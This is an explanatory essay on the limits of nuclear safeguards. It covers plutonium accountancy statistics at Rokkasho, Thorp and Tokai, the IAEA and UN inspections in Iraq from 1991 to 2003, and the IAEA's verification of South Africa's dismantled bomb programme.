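Sampling does not solve the problem at plants that handle liquids, powders and gases, because there the quantities themselves are uncertain. Besides reprocessing plants, these include enrichment plants and factories that make mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel from plutonium and uranium. For each accounting period the operator calculates the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

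MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and measures 385 kg at the end, its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 15 kg. A thief might have taken 15 kg, or some of the four measurements might be slightly wrong. MUF can also be negative, in which case the plant appears to have gained plutonium.

At a reprocessing plant, the first accurate measurement is made in a tank of dissolved fuel. Instruments measure the pressure needed to bubble air through tubes in the liquid, which gives the volume, and a laboratory measures the concentration. During tests at the Rokkasho plant in northern Japan, air collected under sheaths around these tubes and caused false readings, so the operator had to cut the sheaths away at great cost. At a small German plant, inspectors learned that the operator filtered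 its samples before analysis, which left undissolved fuel particles out of the count.

More plutonium clings to the chopped metal tubes that held the fuel. Inspectors estimate the amount by counting neutrons from curium and assuming that the ratio of curium to plutonium is the same there as in the dissolved fuel. Powder also sticks inside equipment, and is called holdup. Some plutonium decays into americium. With so many sources of error, a MUF of exactly zero would be either a coincidence or a sign that someone had adjusted the records.

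### The arithmetic at Rokkasho

Japan designed Rokkasho to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. About 1% of that, or 8,000 kg, is plutonium. If the measurements have a combined error of 1%, the standard error of the annual balance is about 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Even with nothing missing, MUF would be more than 80 kg from zero in roughly one year out of three.

Inspectors have to choose how large MUF must be to raise the alarm. If they accept a false alarm in 5% of years when no material is taken, they must set the threshold 1.645 standard errors above zero, at about 132 kg. Someone who took exactly 132 kg would escape detection half the time, since measurement errors are as likely to lower MUF as to raise it. A loss has to be another 1.645 standard errors larger to have a 95% chance of setting off the alarm. That makes the detectable loss 3.29 × 80 kg, or about 263 kg,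 enough for more than 30 bombs.

The test is nearly useless for detecting the loss of a single significant quantity. If 8 kg disappears, the probability of an alarm rises from 5% to about 6%. A government that put the chance of such a diversion at 20% before the annual balance would lower it only to 19.8% if the balance raised no alarm.

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a similar calculation in 1990 and got 246 kg. Lyman (2005) describes Miller's argument in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* Miller held that the IAEA could not meet its detection goals at large plutonium plants, for political as well as technical reasons. He also thought it fair to judge the agency by those goals. If safeguards fell far short of them, other countries would have little reason to trust the results, and national accounting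 systems might be too weak to deter theft by a plant's own staff.

The IAEA did not claim that accountancy could detect the loss of 8 kg at such a plant. For a time it used a more lenient "accountancy verification goal", based on what instruments could achieve. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, object that the agency had lowered its standard until existing safeguards could meet it. James Lovett, a former IAEA official, made a related complaint in *Physics and Society* (1990). The goal for a plant of Rokkasho's size was 250 kg, based on late-1960s estimates of measurement accuracy. In the mid-1980s the agency decided not to update it, arguing that a stricter figure would penalise operators who measured well. By 1991 the goal had disappeared from the IAEA's criteria.

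Lyman suggests that the world should accept more false alarms, as travellers do at airports. This would do little to help detect small losses. If inspectors accepted a false alarm in 20% of honest years, they would still detect a loss of 8 kg only about 23% of the time. They would also have to investigate an honest operator once every five years on average. Kuperman and colleagues warn that operators who hear too many false alarms may ignore them or switch the system off.

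Better measurements would help more. Lovett thought an error of 0.3% was achievable, which would reduce the detectable loss to about 75 kg. But in 2001 the IAEA still expected an error of 1%, and Shirley Johnson, who once led the agency's Rokkasho project, said in 2006 that even 0.7 to 0.8% would leave the plant far from the goal. At 0.75%, the detectable loss would still be almost 200 kg.

### Balancing the books more often

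The other remedy is to draw up a balance about once a week instead of once a year, a practice called near-real-time accountancy. Less plutonium passes through the plant in a week, so the error is smaller. With 50 balances a year at Rokkasho, each would cover about 160 kg, and a 1% error would be 1.6 kg. On those figures alone, inspectors could detect a sudden loss of a little over 5 kg.

A cheat could respond by taking a little each week. Frequent balances help detect this if the weekly errors are independent, because the errors then partly cancel. The error for the year is 1.6 × √50, or about 11 kg, and the detectable loss is 37 kg instead of 263 kg. But if a badly calibrated tank biases every reading by 1% in the same direction, the errors add up to 80 kg again, and the extra balances don't make a slow diversion easier to detect.

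This calculation also leaves out the error in measuring the plutonium still inside the plant, which matters more when balances are frequent. Lovett cites an estimate that inspectors could detect a loss of 18 kg in one week or 24 kg spread over a year, even with 1% measurement errors. The method relies on statistical tests of the whole series of balances. Lovett favours Page's test, which looks for a change in the rate at which MUF accumulates. The test should work well if theft begins after the plant has run for a long time without any, but it would be much weaker if theft began when the plant opened, because the stolen plutonium would be part of the normal pattern.

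Weekly full inventories are impractical because each takes about a week to prepare, carry out and check. Operators must estimate what is in the pipes and tanks while the plant runs. At Rokkasho, the operator built scale models of the extraction columns and the plutonium evaporator to learn how much they hold. Inspectors check the inventory about every ten days, using fewer samples each time, because the sampling system can draw from only a few tanks at once. Kuperman and colleagues cite a report that one of the plant's automatic instruments has an error of 6%, even with fairly pure mixtures.

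An accident at the British reprocessing plant Thorp tested near-real-time accountancy. In 2001 the plant's operator and Euratom, the European inspectorate, had described the system there as "fully operational". Later, a pipe feeding one of the measuring tanks began to leak, and liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium, more than 20 significant quantities, collected inside the plant. The operator's accountants noticed a discrepancy in March 2005, about eight months after the leak began, and staff confirmed it a month later. The accountants did better than the safety instruments, several of which were broken. But even though nobody was trying to hide the loss, it took eight times longer to notice than the goal for separated plutonium allows. The accident shows that a system that is good on paper can work badly in practice, though a single case cannot show how often this happens.

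### The discrepancies at Tokai

Japan's plants at Tokai accumulated discrepancies in their plutonium accounts large enough for many bombs, although Japan has cooperated with the IAEA for decades and the agency has never accused it of diverting plutonium.

At a MOX fuel factory that opened in 1988, plutonium powder stuck to the inside of the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which the plant handled it. By 1994, material unaccounted for (MUF) had reached about 69 kg. The operator had an instrument for measuring the powder through the glovebox walls, but its error was about 15%. Even if all 69 kg was stuck there, the measurement could be off by about 10 kg, more than a significant quantity. The IAEA asked the operator to cut the gloveboxes open. The operator resisted until an American campaign group made the discrepancy public in 1994, then spent $100 million on removing and cleaning the old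 gloveboxes and installing new ones. In November 1996, it announced that MUF had fallen below 10 kg.

Most of the missing plutonium had evidently been in the plant all along, so the suspicion of diversion was largely unfounded. But inspectors could establish this only because the operator let them see the material in a form they could measure, more than two years after the dispute became public.

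The Tokai site also had scrap containing 100 to 150 kg of plutonium. Much of it was so impure that detectors measured it with errors of 10 to 50%, compared with an accepted standard of 4%. A 10% error on 150 kg is 15 kg, which makes the smallest detectable loss about 49 kg. In 1998 the IAEA announced a five-year programme to make the scrap more uniform so that laboratories could analyse it. Lyman could find no public account of the outcome.

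The largest discrepancy was at Tokai's reprocessing plant. In January 2003 Japan reported that the plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium since 1977 than reactor operators had estimated was in the fuel they sent. A few months later Japan attributed 106 kg of the difference to liquid waste, 29 kg to decay into americium and 12 kg to plutonium stuck to the fuel's metal tubes. That left 59 kg unexplained, or about seven significant quantities. Lyman doubts that anyone could know these amounts so precisely, because plutonium in waste is hard to measure.

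The 206 kg was the difference between a measured amount and the amount a reactor was calculated to have produced, so it was not a MUF in the strict sense. Ehinger and Johnson report that the Tokai discrepancies showed biases specific to each type of reactor. A thief would have no reason to favour one reactor type, so calculation errors probably caused part of the difference, though not necessarily all of it.

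### What cameras and seals add

The IAEA answers such criticism by pointing out that it also relies on containment and surveillance (seals, cameras and other monitors) to show that nobody has moved material in ways the operator did not declare. Ehinger and Johnson concede Miller's technical point, writing that the designers of Rokkasho's safeguards always knew that measurements could not statistically detect the diversion of a significant quantity. The designers therefore added measures to show that the plant was operating as declared, including more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 cameras.

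Twelve of the cameras look down on the spent fuel storage pools, and radiation detectors in the unloading canals show whether an assembly is going in or out. Further inside the plant, inspectors track the liquid from tank to tank. If one tank loses 500 litres, the next should gain the same amount, so anyone who diverted some of the liquid would have to falsify both readings consistently. At the German plant, inspectors tracked 25 tanks this way using the operator's own paper charts. Nobody had certified the charts as genuine, but faking so many consistently by hand would have taken great effort. Inspectors can also arrive at short notice and take unexpected samples.

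Cameras and seals are most convincing for large objects on known routes, such as fuel assemblies or canisters of waste. Kuperman and colleagues argue that they cannot cover much of a reprocessing plant because it has so many pipes, valves, pumps and tanks. A few hundred grams of plutonium diverted through one of those pipes each week would add up to a bomb's worth within a year. CNIC's *Data*, a note on Japan's plutonium by a Tokyo citizens' group, likewise says that small annual discrepancies can add up to a significant quantity over several years.

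The monitors are also not fully independent checks. To save money and space, the IAEA shares many of them with the operator or the Japanese authorities, and it shares its on-site laboratory with the authorities. Most of the systems originally had little or no protection against tampering, and adding it later was expensive. If someone could feed false data to a shared system, several checks might fail together.

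The IAEA's answer is partly convincing, because someone who wanted to take 8 kg from Rokkasho would have to deceive the accountants, the tank monitors and the inspectors on site, which is much riskier than deceiving the accountants alone. But nobody can calculate the combined detection probability as they can for a sample of cans, so a suspicious government has no figure to compare with the 6%. The team that designed the system considered open cooperation by the state and the operator the most important reason for its success, and a state that planned to cheat would presumably cooperate less.

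### Material that never enters the books

Enrichment plants normally make low-enriched uranium for power stations, which is unsuitable for bombs, so inspectors look mainly for signs that a plant has secretly made more highly enriched uranium. In the early 1980s six countries, including the United States and Japan, agreed on an inspection procedure for plants that use centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate the lighter uranium atoms from the heavier ones. David Swindle, a technical adviser to that project, describes the procedure in Physics and Society. Inspectors may ask to enter the centrifuge halls at random, between four and twelve times a year, and the operator must admit them within two hours. They look for altered pipework and hold detectors against the pipes to check that the gas inside is below 20% uranium-235. Since 1995 they have also been able to wipe surfaces for dust,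 because some uranium particles almost always escape and their composition shows how far the plant has enriched uranium.

This makes it risky to produce bomb-grade uranium in a declared plant. But an operator could understate the plant's capacity, bring in undeclared uranium between inspections and remove the extra low-enriched product. Miller, whom Cochran quotes, wrote that safeguards at the time could not detect this. The material balance would not reveal it, because neither the extra uranium nor the extra product would be recorded.

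At every kind of plant, all four quantities in the MUF equation cover only material that the state has declared. If a state left 50 kg of plutonium out of its initial report, its later balances could still show no missing material. Zahradnik notes that a comprehensive agreement also does not prevent a state from building secret facilities. Iraq built such facilities before 1991 while its declared material was under safeguards.

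Where the IAEA has concluded that a state has no undeclared material, it may inspect the declared plants less often. Under this policy, called integrated safeguards, the timeliness goal for spent fuel can lengthen from three months to a year. The reasoning is that diverted fuel would be useless without a secret plant to process it, and that the agency would have found such a plant. If the agency has missed one, it will be checking spent fuel less often in a state that can process it.

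A secret enrichment plant can be small. Miller estimates that centrifuges able to produce 25 kg of 90% enriched uranium a year would fit into about 500 square metres and need less than 100 kilowatts of power. The plant could be much smaller if it started with low-enriched uranium taken from elsewhere.

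## Iraq, 1991 to 2003: a missed programme, then a disbelieved absence

In the 1980s Iraq ran a secret uranium enrichment programme, partly at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad. IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha twice a year but did not discover the programme. In March 2003, after months of far more intrusive inspections, the IAEA reported no sign that Iraq had revived the programme, and the United States and Britain invaded anyway. Governments had already seen inspectors miss a large programme, which made the later finding easier to dismiss.

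### A quarter of Tuwaitha

Iraq had belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1969. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) reports that Iraq had declared two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store at Tuwaitha, which together took up little more than a quarter of the site. The Washington Institute quotes Dimitri Perricos, who led the first inspection after the 1991 Gulf War, as saying he was surprised to find a whole area that safeguards inspectors had never visited. Iraq had done most of its secret development work there.

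The IAEA already had the authority to look beyond what a state declared. The governments that negotiated the model for its comprehensive safeguards agreements had rejected a proposal to limit inspections to material a state had reported. The agency could also request a "special inspection" if a state's information was inadequate. But on routine inspections, inspectors could go only to agreed points in declared facilities, and for 20 years the agency evaluated each facility separately. Many people came to believe that it had no right to look for undeclared material.

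Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that the agency avoided special inspections because demanding one could cause a diplomatic crisis, and in effect forfeited the right to them by not using it. Kelley is an American weapons engineer who later became a deputy leader of the nuclear inspections in Iraq. Pursuit's *Fixing the blind spot in nuclear inspections* blames a gradual drift in the agency's culture. The two explanations are compatible, since inspectors who never use a right will probably stop thinking of it as part of their job.

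The material that inspectors did check was where it should have been, and a British minister told Parliament that the IAEA's pre-war reports had shown no significant diversion (Hansard, 1991). But according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, Iraq planned to seize its highly enriched reactor fuel after the routine inspection of November 1990, enrich some of it further and turn it into metal for a bomb by April 1991. Inspectors visited twice a year and were next due around May, so if Iraq had kept to its timetable, it could have had the metal before they noticed that the fuel was gone. Air raids stopped the work in January, and Iraqi officials later told the IAEA that it had already fallen behind schedule.

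Foreign intelligence services knew more than the IAEA. According to Kelley, the United States knew that a fertiliser plant at Al Qaim was secretly producing uranium concentrate, and bombed it on the third night of the air war. But Coe and Vaynman note that Iraq had hidden the extent and progress of its programme from the Americans too.

An IAEA article later argued that inspectors with the wider powers of an additional protocol would have prevented most of the secret work at Tuwaitha. That is plausible for a site they already visited, but it is less clear that they would have found the centrifuge centre at Rashdiya, in the suburbs of Baghdad, which Iraq did not acknowledge until 1995.

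### The magnets and the car park

In April 1991, after a coalition had driven Iraqi forces out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. The Council gave the nuclear work to the IAEA and created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to deal with the rest. The IAEA set up a separate six-person Action Team, which borrowed inspectors from the agency's safeguards department and from governments.

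The first inspectors reached Tuwaitha in May. Bombs had hit every important building, and someone had since stripped out the equipment and scattered rubble from elsewhere to hide what had been there. Iraq claimed that another site, Tarmiya, made electrical transformers, but the inspectors noticed that its power supply was far too large for that.

Soon after the inspectors left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha. The discs were magnets for electromagnetic separation, a method that bends a beam of charged uranium atoms and separates out the lighter ones, which curve more sharply. The United States had used the method in the 1940s and then abandoned it. American veterans of that work studied the inspectors' photographs of Tarmiya and helped work out what Iraq had been doing there.

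A second team went to look for the magnets. Iraqi officials kept it out of a military camp for three days, and by then the equipment was gone. The inspectors then arrived unannounced at another camp. While guards argued with them at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly 100 heavy vehicles loaded with equipment.

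In July Iraq admitted to three enrichment methods and nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. The uranium contained about 2,800 kg of uranium-235, compared with the 25 kg in a significant quantity, although no plant could have extracted all of it. Iraq still insisted that it had complied with the treaty.

In September, inspectors acting on intelligence found proof of a bomb programme when they raided two buildings in Baghdad. Iraqi officials took back the documents from the first building. At the second, the inspectors refused to hand over the documents, and the Iraqis held the team in the car park for four days, in front of television cameras. The papers included a progress report on the design of an implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a core of fissile material. In October, Iraq admitted that it had done research on nuclear weapons.

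### Anywhere, at any time

Kelley thinks that these inspectors had far more rights than any since the Allies disarmed Germany in 1945. They could enter any site and question anyone, and Iraq had no say over their nationality, their equipment or how long they stayed. It was still difficult to surprise the Iraqis. Inspectors drove themselves and sometimes took roundabout routes, but Iraqis followed them by car and reported their direction by radio. Helicopter crews had to file flight plans in advance. An American U-2 aircraft, repainted in UN markings, photographed sites.

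The Action Team could also check Iraq's account against records from abroad. European and American centrifuge specialists had tracked Iraq's purchases for years, so they searched for particular machines by serial number. They then identified more suppliers from tens of thousands of pages of telexes and purchase orders.

Inspectors also tested Iraq's rivers and found no sign of secret plutonium production. Some other samples were contaminated at the IAEA, and the resulting false alarms led to mistaken accusations against Iraq.

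From 1994 the Action Team kept inspectors in Iraq permanently, and they made about 1,500 visits and interviews over the next four years. Most of the visits were to ordinary factories. The team listed machine tools across the country and kept returning to check the serial numbers to confirm that nobody was using the tools for weapons.

By the end of 1992, the nuclear inspectors had overseen the destruction of most of the facilities and had accounted for, destroyed or removed the highly enriched material. They worked fast because they feared the Security Council might end the inspections, which UNSCOM had at first assumed could take as little as 90 days. Kelley regrets the haste, because the team destroyed carbon-fibre centrifuge rotors before anyone had studied how the designs had developed, and blew up buildings without learning how well the experiments inside had gone. When inspectors later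 asked about such items, Iraqi officials often replied that the team should have known what it was destroying.

### Weapons destroyed in secret

In 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former military head of the nuclear weapons programme, defected to Jordan. The Iraqi government blamed him for past obstruction and handed over a large batch of documents it had withheld. Iraq described its plan to use the reactor fuel and confirmed that it had developed centrifuges at Rashdiya, as the IAEA had long believed. It also disclosed much more about its biological weapons. Governments that were already suspicious learned that inspectors with extraordinary powers had worked in Iraq for four years without uncovering everything.

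Iraq had also made it very hard to prove that its weapons were gone. In the summer of 1991 it had destroyed chemical and biological weapons and missiles without inspectors present, and it later claimed to have few relevant records. To work out whether anything was left, inspectors had to solve an equation much like the one for material unaccounted for:

weapons remaining = produced − used − destroyed under supervision − destroyed in secret

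They had witnessed only the supervised destruction. For everything else they depended on Iraqi papers and witnesses, and on whatever they could dig up.

Iraq said, for example, that it had destroyed 157 R-400 bombs built to carry biological agents. According to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*, excavations in the 1990s uncovered 24 of them and excavations in 2003 accounted for another 104, which left 29 unaccounted for. Finding all 157 would have confirmed that Iraq had destroyed them, but inspectors would still have had to establish how many bombs it had made.

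The largest chemical discrepancy came from an Iraqi air force document that an UNSCOM inspector found in a safe in 1998. It listed 13,000 chemical bombs dropped between 1983 and 1988, during the war with Iran, but Iraq had declared using 19,500. The other 6,500 bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. The discrepancy alone could not show whether Iraq had kept them, a wartime clerk had missed some, or officials had guessed when they wrote the declaration.

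The nuclear accounts were much more complete. According to the IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003), by December 1998 questions remained about the history of the nuclear programme, but there were no unresolved disarmament issues. One reason is that a bomb programme needs uranium, enrichment equipment and specialists, and the agency had most of the known uranium under seal. It could look for a new programme without resolving every detail of the old one.

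### Sixteen weeks of inspections

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, at the time of an American bombing campaign, and did not return for almost four years. The IAEA continued to study satellite images but did not consider them a substitute for visits. Kelley reports that governments gave it almost no information during this period. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body, UNMOVIC, under Hans Blix, who had headed the IAEA in 1991.

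In November 2002, as the United States threatened war, the Council gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply and demanded immediate and active cooperation. Inspectors returned on 27 November. By mid-March, UNMOVIC had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of them new. The IAEA had carried out 237 inspections at 148 sites, 27 of them new.

Iraqi officials let the nuclear inspectors into every site they requested, including presidential compounds and private homes, without conditions or delay. The IAEA drove radiation detectors about 8,000 kilometres around the country and again tested the rivers. The river tests could detect even the small amounts of isotopes coming from Iraqi hospitals, which makes the negative result more convincing.

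Interviews were less satisfactory. UNMOVIC asked for 54 private interviews with scientists and got 14. Only two of the nuclear specialists agreed to speak to the IAEA alone and without a tape recorder. Blix warned that, because of the regime, anything witnesses told inspectors inside Iraq was open to doubt.

On 27 January 2003 Blix told the Security Council that Iraq was cooperating quite well on access but had provided little new evidence about its old weapons. He listed missing chemical bombs, doubts about the nerve agent VX and anthrax, and the possibility that Iraq had kept some Scud missiles. The United Nations' *Security Council Briefed by Chief UN Weapons Experts* (2003) also records his caveat that earlier inspectors had neither claimed that such weapons remained nor ruled them out. Mohamed ElBaradei, who now led the IAEA, thought his agency could give a credible assurance about nuclear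 weapons within a few months.

By 7 March Iraq had begun destroying its Al Samoud 2 missiles, which outside experts had judged able to fly further than the permitted 150 kilometres. In *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*, Blix (2003) estimated that resolving the main disarmament questions would take months rather than weeks or years. ElBaradei reported finding no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme.

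ElBaradei's inspectors had also found that documents describing a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq were forged. Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes that some suspected were for centrifuges, but the only evidence the inspectors found was that it wanted them for rockets. Fewer than a third of Iraq's former centrifuge researchers still worked at the company that had replaced their group.

The inspectors withdrew on 17 and 18 March, and the invasion began the next day. In its final assessment, the IAEA wrote that it had needed two or three more months, and that any assurance would have carried some uncertainty. For instance, it could not verify how Iraq had used some of its HMX, an explosive suitable for nuclear weapons, because no technique can measure how much explosive has already been detonated. Iraq reported moving 32 of its 228 tonnes for civilian use. Inspectors resealed the other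 196 tonnes and followed the paperwork for the 32.

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team, searched the country and investigated the former programmes. Its 2004 report, on which Coe and Vaynman rely, found that Iraq had no banned weapons but planned to resume its programmes after sanctions ended.

### Missing paperwork and hidden weapons

American intelligence agencies concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. According to Coe and Vaynman, who draw on a later official inquiry, this conclusion relied almost entirely on presumption. Analysts knew Iraq was good at concealment, so a lack of direct evidence did not surprise them.

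Under the rule for empty searches, a government that is 90% sure of hidden weapons, and gives inspectors a 30% chance of finding them, will still be 86% sure after they find nothing. If it puts the inspectors' chance at 80%, it will still be 64% sure. Iraq's deceptions in 1991 and its disclosures in 1995 made governments more confident that it had hidden weapons and less confident that inspectors would find them.

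Gaps in the old accounts should have added little to this suspicion. A gap is evidence of a hidden stock only if it would be less likely without one. Iraq had used chemical weapons in a long war and then secretly destroyed others, so its records would probably have had large gaps even if no weapons remained. Blix said in June 2003 that nobody should conclude that something existed "just because it is unaccounted for", according to the United Nations' *UN Inspectors Found No Evidence of Prohibited Weapons Programmes* (2003). He also pointed out that UNSCOM and UNMOVIC had made no significant weapons finds for many years. Iraq itself had declared almost all the weapons that were destroyed before 1998.

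Blix still held Iraq responsible for explaining the gaps, with some justification. Inspectors had found 3,000 pages of documents in a scientist's home, and empty chemical warheads in a bunker so new that someone must have moved them there recently. In February Iraq supplied the names of people who had taken part in the secret destruction. Blix reasoned that a government able to name them must also have records of what they had destroyed. The inspectors left before they could interview more than a few. Interviewing the rest would have been a better test than more arithmetic, because many witnesses questioned separately would have struggled to keep an invented story consistent.

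At the Council's March meeting, the British foreign secretary, Jack Straw, remarked that telling the truth took only seconds (summarised in United Nations, 2003). That is true for a government that decides to confess to having weapons, but a government that has none must also prove that it is telling the truth.

Governments could also have re-examined the reasons for their initial suspicion. If the aluminium tubes and the Niger documents had helped to make a government 90% sure of a nuclear programme, it should have lowered that figure once inspectors had discounted this evidence, even before considering that searches had found nothing.

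### Spies among the inspectors

Iraq long complained that inspectors were spying on it. In January 2003 Blix rejected such allegations about his own staff as far-fetched. The charge is much better supported for the inspections of the 1990s.

Kelley, who was there, writes that nearly all the Americans on the first nuclear teams belonged to the intelligence branches of the US Department of Energy. From 1992 the Action Team's deputy leader was always an American from one of the department's laboratories and the intelligence community. Kelley was one of them. Western intelligence officers briefed inspectors in Bahrain on their way into Iraq and debriefed them on their way out. The team's photographs and daily reports went to UNSCOM, which routinely passed them to the five permanent members of the Security Council.

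Much of this helped the inspectors. Without intelligence they would probably not have found the magnets or known which offices to raid, and the IAEA had no centrifuge experts of its own. More seriously, according to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Iraq may also have infiltrated UNSCOM. When UNSCOM questioned Kamel in Jordan, he demanded that its interpreter leave, saying that the man worked for him.

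Iraq therefore had reason to fear inspections even after it had given up its weapons. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting him. On captured recordings, Iraqi officials discuss whether inspectors' latest demands would endanger the regime. Coe and Vaynman report that almost all the obstructed visits involved sites tied to Saddam's security, while most American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

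This explains Iraq's later obstruction better than its obstruction in 1991, when the convoy was carrying away enrichment equipment and Iraq really was hiding a weapons programme. It also does not fully explain why the inspections of 2002 and 2003 failed to prevent war, since Iraq did open the palaces. Coe and Vaynman contend that, without fear of exposure, Iraq would have accepted inspections thorough enough to satisfy the United States. But they have in mind inspectors stationed permanently throughout the country, whereas Iraq granted access in those months under threat of invasion. The evidence cannot show whether even such permanent inspections would have satisfied Washington.

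### Did the inspections work?

Kelley argues instead that the nuclear inspections succeeded and governments refused to accept the result. By early 2003, he says, the IAEA had thoroughly documented that Iraq had no nuclear programme, but member states were still passing on suspicions that inspectors had settled a decade earlier.

The evidence on nuclear weapons mostly supports Kelley. The IAEA found no revived programme, and neither did the Iraq Survey Group later. UN News' *IAEA chief sees no proof of illegal nuclear activity* (2003) reports that ElBaradei told the Council in February that intrusive inspections could assess whether a state had a nuclear weapons programme even without its full cooperation. But Kelley goes further than the IAEA did at the time, since it still wanted two or three months before giving its assurance. In 2014 Iraq also reported a few kilograms of undeclared uranium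 compounds in Mosul, two years after the agency had concluded that the country had none. That was a real failure of completeness, though the material was not enough to make a bomb.

The argument is weaker for chemical and biological weapons. UNMOVIC found no significant stocks, but it never told the Council that Iraq had none, and Blix said its list of unresolved questions had not shrunk. Governments that wanted to wait could cite the empty searches and the improving access. Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, replied that Iraq had made its limited progress only because an army was waiting nearby. His Russian counterpart, Igor Ivanov, also gave the military build-up some credit, but thought it had made peaceful disarmament possible.

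Iraq had not abandoned its ambitions by 2003, so even a perfect inspection could not have shown that it had. The inspectors' answer was to keep monitoring Iraq after disarmament, as the Council's resolutions provided, and to raise the alarm if it started again. That would have required other governments to keep up the pressure for years, and after 1998 most of them had lost interest.

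## South Africa: checking that a dismantled programme was fully declared

South Africa, like Iraq, destroyed weapons in secret and later had to convince outsiders that none were left. By November 1989 it had built six nuclear bombs and part of a seventh. All used a simple "gun" design, which fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another. Workers took them apart in 1990 and 1991 and melted the uranium into ingots. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, but President F. W. de Klerk did not tell parliament about the bombs until March 1993. By September of that year the IAEA had accepted his government's account, largely because the enrichment plant had kept its logbooks.

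### A shed in the Kalahari

In October 1991 South Africa gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material and facilities that did not mention a weapons programme. Stumpf (1995), who chaired the committee that oversaw the dismantling, argues that South Africa had no duty to mention one. In his view the treaty applies only from the day a state joins, and the IAEA's member states had asked only whether the list was complete.

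Inspectors arrived in November 1991 and found several hundred kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Demetrius Perricos led the team that assessed South Africa's list. He recalls in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from the US government laboratory PNNL, that there was far too much uranium for it to be only fuel for the country's research reactor. He says that if South Africa had not disclosed its weapons programme, the IAEA would have had to do so.

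The IAEA's first published findings, in *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), contained no such suspicion. Acting on a tip, the team had asked to visit Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari desert. It saw a corrugated metal building there and was told that the air force used it for storage and as a workshop. The team took samples and found no evidence of a nuclear test at the site. This was literally correct, because South Africa never carried out a test. But Stumpf says that in 1987 workers had put up a corrugated iron shed over one of the site's two test shafts, so the inspectors had almost certainly been standing on top of that shaft.

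### Fifteen years of logbooks

All the highly enriched uranium came from one pilot plant, which ran from the end of 1974 to February 1990. To learn whether South Africa had declared all of it, inspectors had to work out how much the plant had made. They first drew up a balance for uranium-235, the isotope that enrichment concentrates:

uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in enriched products + uranium-235 in the leftover depleted uranium

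South Africa had measured its highly enriched uranium carefully, but not its depleted uranium, which was worth little. Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, puts the depleted uranium at 370,643 kg, in some 600 cylinders. It averaged 0.456% uranium-235, with a standard error of 0.071 percentage points, or 263 kg of uranium-235 across the whole stock. South African officials therefore gave the uncertainty as 526 kg (two standard errors), or 21 significant quantities. Cochran's own estimate of the uncertainty is 256 kg, or about ten significant quantities.

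With a standard error of 263 kg and the same 5% rates of false alarms and misses as in the Rokkasho calculation, the smallest detectable loss would be about 865 kg. Cochran estimates that South Africa declared 647 to 664 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, so the balance could not have reliably detected even the loss of the entire stock.

The balance showed a discrepancy, but officials said that the uncertainty in the balance was more than five times as large as the discrepancy. From this, Cochran infers that South Africa declared 88 to 105 kg less uranium-235 than the balance implied. Measurement error alone would produce a gap of at least that size about 70% of the time, so the discrepancy was weak evidence of cheating, even though it amounted to about four significant quantities.

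The second method was to calculate how much the plant could have produced from when and how it had run. By Cochran's count, it made highly enriched uranium for about 115 months. For the rest of its 15 years it was under construction, restarting, broken down or making reactor fuel. By his figures, it produced an average of five to six kilograms of uranium-235 a month, so it needed more than four months to make one significant quantity and about ten to make enough for a Hiroshima-type bomb. To hide a bomb's worth, South Africa would have had to disguise months of production, for example as a shutdown, so inspectors studied the shutdowns closely.

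They could do this only because South Africa had kept far more records than it had to. Safeguards agreements require a state to keep records for five years, but many of the plant's records went back to the mid-1970s. They included registers of what went in and came out, and records of electricity consumption from 1980. The inspector who reconstructed the plant's history told PNNL that his team recalculated 15 years of operations with hand calculators. South Africa also let the agency take samples of the paper. The FBI and agencies from other countries examined the samples, and all found that the dates were genuine.

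That makes it unlikely that someone forged the logbooks later to deceive the inspectors. Staff are also unlikely to have falsified them at the time, since for most of the plant's life South Africa had no serious plan to join the treaty. But both calculations used records from the same organisation, so they were not fully independent. The South Africans also refused to name their foreign uranium suppliers or show the shipping documents. This mattered because a plant fed with imported low-enriched uranium instead of natural uranium could have made much more bomb material. Without the documents, the inspectors had to rely on laboratory analysis, which found no sign of such feed.

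After four more visits, the IAEA reported in *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) that further records and explanations had substantially reduced the discrepancy. It gave no figure for what remained, but judged it "reasonable to conclude" that the plant could have made about as much highly enriched uranium as South Africa had declared. It put off resolving a similar discrepancy at a larger plant, which made only low-enriched uranium for power stations.

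### Matching the bomb parts

After de Klerk's announcement, the IAEA also had to check that the weapons were gone. Its inspectors had never handled a nuclear weapon, so weapons experts joined the team. They interviewed senior staff and visited the workshops, the vaults and an old coal mine where South Africa had temporarily stored its first bomb. South Africa had listed some of these places in advance and opened others when the team asked.

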